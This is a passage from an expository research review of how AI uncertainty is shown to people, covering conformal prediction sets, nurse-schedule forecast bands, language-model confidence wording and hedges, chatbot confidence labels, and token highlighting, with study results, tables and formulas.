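| Conformal set contains the right answer | 94.1% | 91.8% | 98.2% |
| Average size of conformal set | 1.68 | 2.49 | 1.82 |
| Effect on human accuracy: list of three vs no help | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Effect on human accuracy: conformal set vs no help | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
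| Effect on human accuracy: conformal set vs list of three | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The effects in the last three rows are values of Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' average accuracy divided by the typical spread between people. All were statistically significant except the 0.3 for images. On the sentiment task, people with conformal sets were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for people with lists of three.

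People with conformal sets classified names much faster than both other groups (*d* = 0.9 for each comparison), but speed did not differ significantly on the other two tasks. On the sentiment task, people without help were the fastest on average. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that the time people spend considering a set can cancel out what they save by having fewer options.

The trial provides good evidence that a set of varying length is more helpful than a fixed list, but neither is clearly the best way to use the model. People were more accurate than the model at identifying images, but on the other two tasks the model's top answer was right more often than any group of participants. On the sentiment task, someone who always accepted the model's top answer would have been about 8 percentage points more accurate than people with conformal sets.

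Hiding the model's ranking of the listed sentiments may have contributed to this. When a list of three contained the right sentiment, the model's top answer was correct 71% of the time (67.2 divided by 94.4). By the same calculation, participants given these lists chose correctly at most 59% of the time.

Conformal sets improved accuracy most when they contained a single answer. In another test with 50 people, the researchers lengthened the sentiment sets to an average of 2.77 answers, and accuracy fell to 56.9%. Accuracy at each set size stayed about the same, but fewer sets contained just one answer. A set with one answer is much like the model's top answer with a high confidence score, so some of the benefit might have come from telling people when the model was sure, which a confidence score could also do. The trial didn't test this because no group saw the top answer with its confidence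 score.

People with conformal sets chose an answer from the set 95%, 92% and 99% of the time, close to the stated coverages of 94%, 92% and 98%. People with lists of three did so slightly more often on images and sentiment. The researchers suggest that sets of varying size may better show people when to trust them. But a longer list is also more likely to contain whatever answer a person already had in mind. And people who choose an answer outside the set 8% of the time benefit only if the set is wrong in those cases.

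### Equal coverage and unequal help

A follow-up by Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested whether prediction sets help equally with different groups of cases. Its 600 participants identified people's occupations from photographs or short biographies, or emotions from voice recordings. Some saw sets made with a single threshold, while others saw sets made with a separate threshold for each age group or gender, which is often recommended to make coverage fair.

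In the photographs, separate thresholds reduced the largest coverage gap between age groups from 11.4 to 2.6 percentage points. But they did this by making sets larger for the groups that were harder for the model, and the largest gap in average set size grew from 0.75 to 3.16 answers. Compared with no help, sets made with separate thresholds raised the odds of a right answer by 37% for photographs of younger people but lowered them by 9% for photographs of older people. Sets made with a single threshold raised the odds by 34% for younger people and 8% for older people.

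The figures for older people are uncertain because neither differed significantly from no effect. However, separate thresholds made the benefits less equal in all three tasks. Differences in set size between groups matched differences in benefit much better than differences in coverage did, so the researchers recommend equalising set sizes instead. But sets for the harder groups would then leave out the right answer more often.

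### Why the best use of a set is unclear

A more basic objection, from Hullman and colleagues, is that a prediction set doesn't show which of its members are more likely, so there is no single best way to use it. A rational person can use a calibrated probability to decide what to do once she knows how bad each kind of error would be.

Suppose two patients send a doctor photographs of a skin condition, and for both of them the set contains eczema, psoriasis and melanoma. The calibrated probabilities behind the two sets could be very different:

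| | Eczema | Psoriasis | Melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| First patient | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Second patient | 50% | 30% | 20% |

If missing a melanoma is 20 times as bad as referring a patient unnecessarily, the doctor should refer anyone whose probability *p* of melanoma satisfies

$$20p > 1 - p, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{1}{21} \approx 4.8\%$$

She should refer the second patient but not the first. With only the sets, she would have no reason to treat them differently.

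People could reasonably use the same prediction set in several ways. Suppose a doctor initially thinks the chances of eczema, psoriasis and melanoma are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, then sees a set with 95% coverage that contains only psoriasis and melanoma. She might give these two a combined probability of 95% and keep them in the same proportion as before. This makes melanoma 32% likely, but it wrongly applies the coverage to a single case. She might instead rule out eczema and treat the other two as equally likely, which makes melanoma 50% likely but ignores what she knew before.

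A doctor who had seen many earlier sets along with the true diagnoses could work out how often patients with each set had melanoma, but the software could have shown her those probabilities directly.

One use of prediction sets has a clear justification. Hullman and colleagues describe a proof by Kiyani and colleagues that someone who knows only the set and its coverage, and wants the best guarantee against a bad outcome, should compare the worst result each action could have under any answer in the set and pick the action whose worst result is least bad. This rule suits a doctor who wants to avoid disaster when choosing a treatment, but it suits a bank less well because a bank can accept some bad loans if the others earn enough.

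*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) cites decision theory to support using conformal sets for high-stakes work with AI. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) points out that the earlier results assume the outcome does not depend on the action. That assumption fails when a doctor chooses a treatment that changes how the patient's illness develops, so the paper proposes sets for such decisions.

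Probabilities also have problems, as Hullman and colleagues acknowledge. Calibrating them can take an impractical amount of data when there are many possible answers. A doctor who has examined the patient may also have information the model lacks, so even calibrated probabilities may be wrong given what she knows. And people don't necessarily use probabilities rationally. In the earlier trials of numerical confidence, people adjusted how often they followed the model without becoming significantly more accurate.

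### Sets compared with answers that have scores

Hullman also helped compare sets and scores directly in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024). The study's 600 participants each labeled 16 photographs, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. A quarter had no help. The others saw the model's top answer with its score, its top ten answers with their scores, or a conformal set without scores, ordered by the model's confidence.

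Overall, people were right 41% of the time without help, 63% with the top answer, 64% with the top ten and 66% with the set. The differences were larger on photographs that the researchers had altered, for example by adding blur or snow:

| Altered photographs | Average set size | No help | Top answer | Top ten | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for the model | 17 | – | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
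| Hard, smaller sets | 30 | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Hard, larger sets | 91 | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

Sets were the least helpful of the three displays when the model was correct and confident, and the most helpful when it was badly wrong. But the researchers defined a hard photograph as one where the model gave the right answer a low probability. Its top answer was therefore correct for only one of the 20 hard altered photographs, while the sets contained the right answer for 18. The comparison shows that sets can protect people from a confident mistake, but it doesn't measure how often people would need that protection in ordinary use.

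*On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, an earlier study with 120 participants, found that people performed better with prediction sets than with the top answer alone. According to Cresswell and colleagues, the study had a similar problem, because some of its images were hand-picked to highlight cases where the top answer was wrong.

People shown the largest sets did no better than those without any help, so Zhang and colleagues suggest that showing nothing may sometimes be best. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) develops this idea, using data from earlier experiments to learn when to show people a set.

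Participants described different strategies, which supports the point that there is no obvious way to use a set. About 39% of those with sets said they looked at the set first and then judged whether its answers were plausible, while about 23% said they formed their own idea first and then checked it against the set. Software can make the choice simpler by requiring people to pick an answer from the set. In an experiment by Straitouri and Rodriguez that both papers cite, people were more accurate with this restriction than when they could choose freely. However, the restriction prevents people from answering correctly when the set omits the correct answer.

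### Uncertainty bands for nurse schedules

When a model predicts a number, the equivalent of a prediction set is a *prediction interval*, a range of likely values. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, October 2026) tested how 16 hospital staff read such intervals. Twelve of them planned shifts as ward managers or assistant managers. A prototype forecast how many nurses a ward would need over the next 30 days and how many would be absent. The study did not test whether conformal prediction produces good intervals, because the researchers drew the 95% intervals by hand to suit the tasks.

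All participants used three versions of the forecast. One showed only a line. Another added a shaded band around the line, with a note that a wider band meant more uncertainty. The last also showed how earlier forecasts had compared with what happened.

Participants were very good at finding the days that needed a change to the schedule. Their average F1 score, which combines the share of chosen days that were right with the share of right days that were chosen, was at least 0.94 out of 1 with every version. They did much worse at finding the days with the most or least uncertainty. With the band alone, they scored 0.38 for the least uncertain days of the care forecast and 0.31 for the most uncertain days of the absence forecast. Many looked for the highest or lowest point of the band instead of its widest or narrowest part, even after reading the note.

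The band also made people less confident in their decisions. Average confidence was 5.00 out of 7 with the line alone, 3.94 with the band, and 4.44 with the band and the past forecasts. The drop probably reflects confusion at least in part, since most people misread the band, although lower confidence could be healthy if they had been too sure of the forecasts. Confidence was not significantly related to how well people did on the tasks.

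Even people who broadly understood the band were not sure how to use it. One asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty?", and another said that hearing the program was uncertain did not help a planner much. The second person did suggest scheduling extra staff on days when the forecast of absences was very uncertain. Rollwagen and colleagues recommend putting advice like this in the display.

Such advice would require deciding how cautious to be. If a ward will probably need six nurses and the band runs from five to eight, a planner who wants to avoid almost any shortage should schedule eight. To decide whether seven would be enough, she would have to know how likely the ward is to need an eighth nurse, and weigh the harm of being one short against the cost of an extra shift.

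## What a language model knows and what its readers believe

A chatbot usually answers in plain prose, with no interval, list of alternatives or score. Readers have to judge from the text how likely the answer is to be right. The model may have a better estimate, but that estimate rarely appears in the text. In experiments published in 2025, Steyvers and colleagues found that the models' own confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than readers' judgments did.

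### Two estimates of the same answer

A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. For a multiple-choice question, the researchers looked at the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D and scaled them to add up to 1:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{P(\text{chosen letter})}{P(A)+P(B)+P(C)+P(D)}$$

If a model gives A a probability of 0.45 and the other three letters a combined 0.30, its confidence in A is 0.45 divided by 0.75, or 60%. A short written answer has no letters to compare, so the researchers showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and compared the probabilities it gave those two words.

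GPT-3.5 (first released in 2022) and PaLM 2 (2023) answered exam questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o mini (2024) answered trivia questions. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right without seeing the model's confidence.

The models' confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about three times in four (AUC 0.75 to 0.78), while readers' estimates were higher for the right answer about six times in ten (AUC 0.59 to 0.60). Readers who thought they knew a subject well were not detectably better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

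Readers also tended to overestimate how often the models were right, especially on the exam questions. Some of this may be because the researchers picked roughly equal numbers of questions from each level of model confidence, which made hard questions more common than usual. GPT-4o mini was right on 85% of a larger set of trivia questions but only 63% of those in the experiment, so a reader who had learned to expect 85% would seem badly overconfident. The choice of questions can't explain the readers' low AUC, though, because AUC depends only on the order of their estimates.

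### Longer answers and surer wording

In the second experiment, the researchers told the models to write as if they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of each answer, whatever their actual confidence. Each explanation came in three lengths. The long ones had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. The shortest were a single sentence of about nine words that gave only the answer and the level of certainty.

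The 179 participants believed the answers more when the wording was more confident or the explanation was longer. Their AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the single sentence, so the extra text did not help. Both figures are low partly because the wording was often misleading. It could express confidence in an answer to which the model gave a low probability.

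Telling a model to sound unsure can also change its reasoning or its answer. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that two carts that collide and stick together have the same velocity. When told to be unsure, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible for carts stuck together. One short version ended with a different answer. Some readers may therefore have reacted to bad reasoning as well as to the words "not sure". In another experiment, with 81 people, the models instead rewrote their original explanations to sound more or less certain, and the results were similar.

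It is not clear why models write so confidently about answers to which they assign a low probability of being correct. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may be responsible, because people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. Another possibility is that once a model has written an answer, it continues with whatever text best fits that answer.

### Matching the words to the model's confidence

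The researchers' remedy was to choose the wording according to the model's confidence *p*:

$$\text{wording} = \begin{cases}\text{"not sure"} & p \le \theta_1\\ \text{"somewhat sure"} & \theta_1 < p \le \theta_2\\ \text{"sure"} & p > \theta_2\end{cases}$$

For GPT-3.5, the two thresholds were 65% and 75%. The researchers tested this rule on responses from the second experiment, not on new readers. They kept only the responses where the person had happened to see the wording that the rule would have chosen.

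| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC: model's confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUC: readers, original explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| AUC: readers, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |
| Calibration error: model's confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Calibration error: readers, original explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Calibration error: readers, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |

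Matched wording closed between a third and two thirds of the gap in AUC. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the thresholds that worked best on these same responses. Averaged over all the thresholds they tried, the AUC for GPT-3.5's readers was 0.649, still above the original 0.589.

The simulation also can't show how people would react to matched wording over time. Everyone in the second experiment saw "I am sure" attached to many doubtful answers. People who saw it only with answers that were likely to be right might learn to take it more seriously, or might stop noticing it.

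Participants in the exam tasks also gave their own answers, and matched wording did not make those answers more accurate. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer to those questions was right 39% of the time. Matched wording helped participants judge which of the model's answers were wrong, but they did not know enough to correct them.

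### "I'm not sure" and "it's not clear"

A model's expression of doubt is more useful to someone who can look for the answer elsewhere. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Most also saw answers that the researchers had collected in 2023 from an AI search engine, Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Four of the eight answers were wrong.

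For two groups, half of the answers began with a hedge. One group saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the other saw impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The table gives the researchers' statistical estimates of how often people were right.

| What people saw | All questions | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |
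| AI, no hedges | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI, impersonal hedges | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| AI, first-person hedges | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |

Only the first-person hedges made people significantly more accurate than those who saw the AI's answers without hedges. Kim and colleagues conclude that the choice of words matters, but the two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other in accuracy or in how often they agreed with the AI.

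First-person hedges may have made people warier of the whole system. They don't seem to have worked mainly by drawing attention to particular answers, since people in that group agreed with 73% of the hedged answers and 80% of the others, a smaller difference than in the impersonal group (71% and 85%). The first-person group was less willing to use the system in future than either of the other groups that had AI, and more likely than the impersonal group to attribute the hedges to the system's own limitations (21% compared with 7%).

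The researchers attached the hedges at random, so the hedges were unrelated to whether an answer was right. They still helped because almost any reason to check the AI's answer would have been useful. The AI was right only half the time, while people without it, who nearly always searched the internet, were right on about three quarters of the questions.

Random hedges would be much less helpful with a better AI. In the impersonal group, people were right 94.8% of the time when the AI gave a right answer without a hedge and 83.1% when it gave one with a hedge. When the AI was wrong, the hedge raised their accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0%. If people reacted in the same way to an AI with accuracy *a*, hedging an answer at random would change their accuracy, in percentage points, by

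$$\Delta = 15.2\,(1-a) - 11.7\,a$$

Random hedging raises people's accuracy on average only if the AI is right less than about 57% of the time. If the AI is right 90% of the time, each random hedge would lower their accuracy by about 9 points on average. Choosing which answers to hedge therefore matters more as a model becomes more accurate.

The strength of the wording also affects how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", and 88% of the time when it began "I'm sure it's". The rate was 52% for "I'm pretty sure" and 80% for "I'm pretty certain", though the two phrases seem almost interchangeable. Some of that difference may be chance, because all the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests that each probably comes from about 25 responses.

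In 2025, Xu, Song and Lee tested three levels of expressed uncertainty with 156 people who played the word-guessing game Codenames with advice from a simulated language model. Medium uncertainty produced the most trust, the most satisfaction and the best performance, regardless of how accurate the advice was. If this holds outside the game, a developer who wants satisfied users could make a chatbot always sound moderately unsure, and users couldn't tell from its wording which answers to doubt.

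In *人机互动中不确定性表达的双重效应* (2025), a Chinese study of the "dual effects" of expressing uncertainty, 547 people discussed a controversial scientific topic with a language model. When the model expressed strong uncertainty, people trusted the information and its source less, but had longer conversations with more turns. The researchers interpret the longer conversations as a sign that people wanted to find out more.

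### How good the models' own confidence is

Even wording that perfectly matches a model's confidence can convey only as much information as that confidence contains. Yona and colleagues argued in May 2026 that researchers can now get well-calibrated confidence from language models, but that this confidence still doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones well enough. The AUCs they found in earlier work on factual questions were mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. The models they name, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may do better.

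They simulated what this would mean for a model that refuses to answer when it is unsure. The simulated model was well calibrated, was wrong 25% of the time and had an AUC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5%, it had to withhold 52% of its right answers, or 39 of the 75 right answers in every 100. With an AUC of 0.85, it would still withhold about 28% of its right answers, and it would need an AUC of at least 0.95 to withhold less than 5%.

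Yona and colleagues therefore want models to give doubtful answers with a hedge instead of withholding them. They propose *faithful uncertainty*, where the wording reflects how consistently the model would give the same answer. "I am confident" would mean that the model would probably repeat the answer if asked again. A developer can check this without knowing whether the answer is true.

Readers mainly want to know whether an answer is true, but a model that gives the same wrong answer every time would sound sure of it and still count as faithful. Yona and colleagues accept this, and call such errors "honest mistakes" that only more knowledge can fix. Other researchers hope to find a better signal of truth inside the models, but Yona and colleagues doubt that one exists for every obscure fact.

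Models also have trouble judging what they can do before they try. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chances of success on 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most did better than chance at telling easier tasks from harder ones. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

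The researchers then offered each model nine tasks in a row as paid contracts. A success earned $1, a failure cost $1, and the model could turn any contract down. Each model could do half the tasks, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures and began accepting only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and earned roughly nothing.

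Claude Sonnet 3.5 earned more even though its estimates did not get better at separating the tasks it could do from those it couldn't. Suppose a model thinks it has at least a 60% chance on every task, so it accepts them all. If it becomes more cautious and accepts only the half that it considers most promising, it may succeed on 60% of those. It then earns an average of 10 cents per contract offered:

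$$0.5 \times (0.6 \times \$1 - 0.4 \times \$1) = \$0.10$$

The model could already rank the tasks to some extent, but the ranking was useless as long as its estimates were so high that it accepted every task.

Models did not reliably get better at estimating their chances of success as they worked through a longer task. Ten models worked on 500 software problems and updated their estimates after every step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only four models, all from OpenAI, were significantly better at telling success from failure at the end than at the start. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025. A user who asks such a model whether it can finish a job should therefore expect an optimistic answer, even when the work is well under way.

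### Making hedges match

Models from 2025 still tended to leave much of their confidence out of their wording. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on people's ratings of how confident different phrases sound, and used it to score how confident the wording of answers sounded. They compared these scores with other measures of confidence. The table shows the AUCs for GPT-5 mini on three sets of factual questions.

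| Source of the confidence score | SimpleQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wording | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Wording when told to hedge if unsure | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| A number the model gives when asked | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Agreement between repeated answers | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.81 |

On NQ-Open and PopQA, the model's ordinary wording was little better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Telling the model to hedge helped a little, but asking it to state its confidence as a number helped much more. The wording was a better guide on SimpleQA, where GPT-5 mini was right only about 20% of the time. This may be because the researchers counted a refusal to answer as zero confidence.

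The same hedge may also mean different things in different conversations. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reports that the confidence that models express in words varies greatly with topic and context, and is inconsistently calibrated.

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, developed software that rewrites an answer to sound as certain as it should. It first estimates how confident the original answer sounds to different readers, as an average and a spread, because one person may take "probably" to mean 60% and another 80%. It then corrects the average *μ* using a formula fitted to answers already marked right or wrong:

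$$\mu' = \sigma\bigl(w\,\mathrm{logit}(\mu) + b\bigr)$$

Here logit(*μ*) is the logarithm of the odds, *μ*/(1 − *μ*), and *σ* turns the result back into a probability. The fitted numbers *w* and *b* measure how far the model's wording tends to be from its accuracy. With *w* = 0.5 and *b* = −0.5, for example, an answer that sounds 90% certain should sound 65% certain, and one that sounds 70% certain should sound 48% certain. The software looks up hedging phrases that convey about the right level and spread, and a language model uses them to rewrite the answer.

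In tests on five open models, including Gemma 4, this reduced calibration error by up to 58%. But the correction does not change the order of the answers as long as *w* is positive, so a wrong answer that sounded more certain than a right one will still have a higher target. To improve discrimination, the software would need a better signal than the original wording. It can use token probabilities or the agreement between repeated answers, which for GPT-5 mini separated right from wrong much better than ordinary wording on two of the three sets of questions.

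Language models, rather than people, judged how confident each hedging phrase sounds, so the rewritten answers may need adjusting for human readers. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, people also had more confidence in an answer just because it was longer.

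## Confidence labels and highlighted words in chatbots

A developer can display uncertainty separately from an answer instead of rewording the answer to sound more or less certain. A label or percentage can sit under the answer, or shading can mark the doubtful words. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) studied how chatbot users in the United States respond to labels, percentages and sources, using 8 interviews, a survey of 1,000 people and an experiment with 5,151.

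### What people think "confidence" means

The interviewees, who were all under 30, agreed that it would help to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what a figure such as 85% meant. Some took it to be the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

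How people interpret a chatbot's confidence score affects what they do next. Suppose a chatbot gives the dose of a medicine with 85% confidence. Someone who reads this as the chance of being right will expect about one such answer in seven to be wrong, and may look up the dose. Someone who thinks the chatbot has already checked the dose has no reason to look it up. Warren and colleagues suggest that developers explain what the number represents and how the software calculates it.

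In the survey, 79% of people said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health or medical advice, compared with 42% for games and role-playing. But asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked among the least common ways they checked answers. They were more likely to search online or look at the chatbot's sources.

### How far a label changes people's judgement

In the experiment, each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about caring for a snake plant, calculating an acceleration or taking a blood pressure drug. The wrong answer about the plant, for example, recommended daily watering and direct sunlight.

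Some screenshots showed only the answer. Others added a "high" or "low" confidence label, a larger bubble with the same information, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence. The confidence level was unrelated to whether the answer was correct. Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5.

| Answers | Average rated accuracy |
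|---|---|
| Right | 3.78 |
| Wrong | 3.63 |
| Shown with high confidence | 3.77 |
| Shown with low confidence | 3.62 |

The confidence level and the correctness of the answer had similarly small effects on people's ratings. Even answers shown with low confidence scored above the middle of the scale.

A rough calculation shows how little people could tell from the answers. If ratings follow a bell curve, the AUC depends on *d*, the difference between two average ratings divided by the typical spread:

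$$\mathrm{AUC} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. The spread was about 0.9 points, so the gap between right and wrong answers gives an AUC of about 0.55. If every right answer had carried a high-confidence label and every wrong one a low-confidence label, the two effects together would have raised the AUC only to about 0.59. People might pay more attention to labels they had found reliable, but nobody in this experiment had a chance to learn whether the labels were reliable.

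Before participants knew whether the answer was right, those who saw a confidence label or source icons trusted the chatbot slightly more than those who saw a percentage. Most of the interviewees, however, had preferred percentages to labels. More trust does not mean a better indicator when many of the answers are wrong, because a good indicator would raise trust in right answers and lower it in wrong ones. Its average effect on trust could therefore be zero.

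After the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect on trust, and participants trusted right answers far more than wrong ones (*d* = 1.94). The indicators may still be useful, because they are meant for people who don't yet know whether an answer is right.

Trust fell by an average of 1.42 points when the answer turned out to be wrong and rose by 0.45 when it was right. On average across right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points if the chatbot had expressed high confidence and by 0.41 if it had expressed low confidence. Warren and colleagues think people may judge confident errors especially harshly, and suggest that cautious indicators may be preferable. Part of the difference may arise because high confidence had already raised people's trust, so their trust had further to fall.

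Regular users may be more forgiving than people who have seen a chatbot answer one question. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Of these, 49% said that plausible but false answers had not changed their trust in language models, while 31% reported a significant loss of trust.

Participants in the screenshot experiment could not open the sources and did not have to make any decision based on the answer, so the experiment measured first impressions. Someone about to take a medicine might pay more attention to a warning. Four of the six authors list an affiliation with Meta, which has its own chatbot.

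### Uncertainty for an answer, a step or a word

A single score for a long answer doesn't show which part is doubtful. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three levels of detail for showing uncertainty. Its 192 participants, none of whom worked in medicine, each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024. Four of the model's answers were wrong. Participants could open the links in each answer or search the web.

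Everyone read the same answers. A quarter of the participants saw no uncertainty, and the others saw one of these displays:

- **Whole answer:** The researchers asked the model to state its uncertainty as a percentage, which appeared as a red bar under the text.
- **Reasoning steps:** The model divided its answer into a central claim and arguments for or against it, and gave each an uncertainty score. The researchers adjusted the scores using an existing method and displayed the claim and arguments as a diagram.
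- **Words:** The software used the probability that the model had given to each token as it wrote. Words with higher uncertainty had a darker red background.

Some words consist of several tokens, so the software averaged the logarithms of their probabilities:

$$u = 1 - \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right)$$

Here *u* is the uncertainty of a word, *n* is its number of tokens and *pᵢ* is the probability of token *i*. A word made of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 would have an uncertainty of about 29%.

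The researchers estimated these rates of agreement and accuracy:

| Display | Agreed when the model was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Reasoning steps | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

Marking words raised overall agreement from 67.4% to 73.0%, the only significant change in agreement. It rose by about 6 percentage points for right answers and 6 for wrong ones. Since half the answers were wrong, the gain and the loss cancelled out. With a model that was right 90% of the time, the same changes would raise accuracy by almost 5 points:

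$$0.9 \times 5.9 - 0.1 \times 5.6 \approx 4.8$$

As in the early studies of explanations, that gain would not show that people had become better at recognising errors. The harm may also be larger than these estimates. In a separate table in the paper, agreement with wrong answers was 47.2% without a display and 58.3% with marked words, a difference of 11 points.

People checked outside sources less often when uncertainty was marked on reasoning steps. They opened links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for those who saw no uncertainty, and searched the web on 24.7% instead of 34.2%. They didn't agree with the model any more often, and they were less confident in their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people studied the diagram instead of checking elsewhere. One participant saw no need to check because the AI had already summarised "all key information".

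Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so the drop in checking did no visible harm in this study. That may be because checking didn't help much. One participant who reported verifying answers carefully still got only half of them right.

### Scores that people did not use well

The researchers suggest that the displays may have failed to improve accuracy because language models' uncertainty estimates are often overconfident. That explanation does not fit the whole-answer scores very well. The four wrong answers had uncertainty scores of 87%, 75%, 55% and 42%, while three of the right ones had 52%, 21% and 7%. The wrong answer has the higher uncertainty in 11 of the 12 possible pairs of one of these wrong answers and one of these right ones.

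Seven answers are far too few to show that the model's scores are reliable in general. But the scores were a useful signal here, and participants who saw them were, if anything, slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than people who had no scores. Some said they could not tell how the software calculated the uncertainty. Others treated a high score as a reason to investigate, but on questions this hard they may not have found the right answer. Like the hospital staff planning nurse schedules, participants had a measure of uncertainty but no clear way to act on it.

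### The display or the estimate

The displays also differed in how the researchers estimated uncertainty and how they presented it, so these results don't establish that marking words makes people agree or that marking steps makes them check less. The diagram rearranged the answer into arguments for and against a claim, which might have discouraged checking even without any scores. Token probabilities measure how predictable each word was to the model, not whether a statement is true, so a false sentence made of predictable words may have little shading, which could reassure readers.

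Villavicencio and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that each level of detail needs its own method and that using one method for all three would be unrealistic. They also checked that the displays did not obviously contradict each other. The experiment is therefore a fair comparison of three possible products, but it can't show which difference between them mattered. Researchers could separate the effects by averaging token probabilities over words, steps and whole answers, and displaying the results similarly at each level.

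An earlier experiment kept the display the same and changed only the estimate. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, gave 30 programmers three pieces of faulty code from Codex, an OpenAI model, to correct. Each programmer saw one piece without highlights, one with the least probable tokens highlighted, and one with highlights on the tokens that nine other programmers had tended to change when correcting the same code. Both methods highlighted about the same amount of text.

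| | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Tokens others had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (limit of 10 minutes) | 9.28 min | 9.58 min | 8.61 min |
| Code tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Highlighted tokens changed | – | 26.1% | 64.7% |
| Usefulness of highlights (1 to 7) | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

Programmers were significantly faster with highlights based on other people's changes than with highlights based on token probabilities, and found them more useful. The difference in tests passed was not significant. In one task, converting a number to base 7, Codex's code wrongly added a zero to the end of every result. The highlights based on people's changes marked only that zero, while those based on probability marked ordinary, correct commands such as "if" and "return".

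A token can be improbable just because there are many good alternatives. A programmer can give a new variable almost any name, for instance, so no single name is very likely. The better highlights had an unrealistic advantage because they came from people who had already corrected the same code. A working product would have to predict which parts of new code need changing. The experiment shows that the estimate can matter a great deal even if the display stays the same, but it doesn't show that developers can produce such good estimates for new code.

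### Turning a warning into a task

*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system meant to make warnings easier to act on. The system ranks the doubtful parts of a long answer, which can be single details, whole sentences or claims that may conflict. For each one, it explains what might be wrong and suggests how to check it. The study, with 18 people, compared this system with a version in which each sentence had only a label showing low, medium or high support.

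Participants checked two long answers from Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, as if preparing them for a teammate. They used U-Lens for one answer and the labels for the other, and could make five checks on each.

| | Support labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Checks spent on passages without errors | 1.75 of 5 | 0.13 of 5 |
| Total time | 28.8 min | 22.3 min |
| Correct judgements about the checked passages | 62.5% | 72.5% |

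U-Lens reduced wasted checks and saved time, but the difference in correct judgements was not significant. After finding a suspicious passage, people still have to find good evidence and interpret it correctly.

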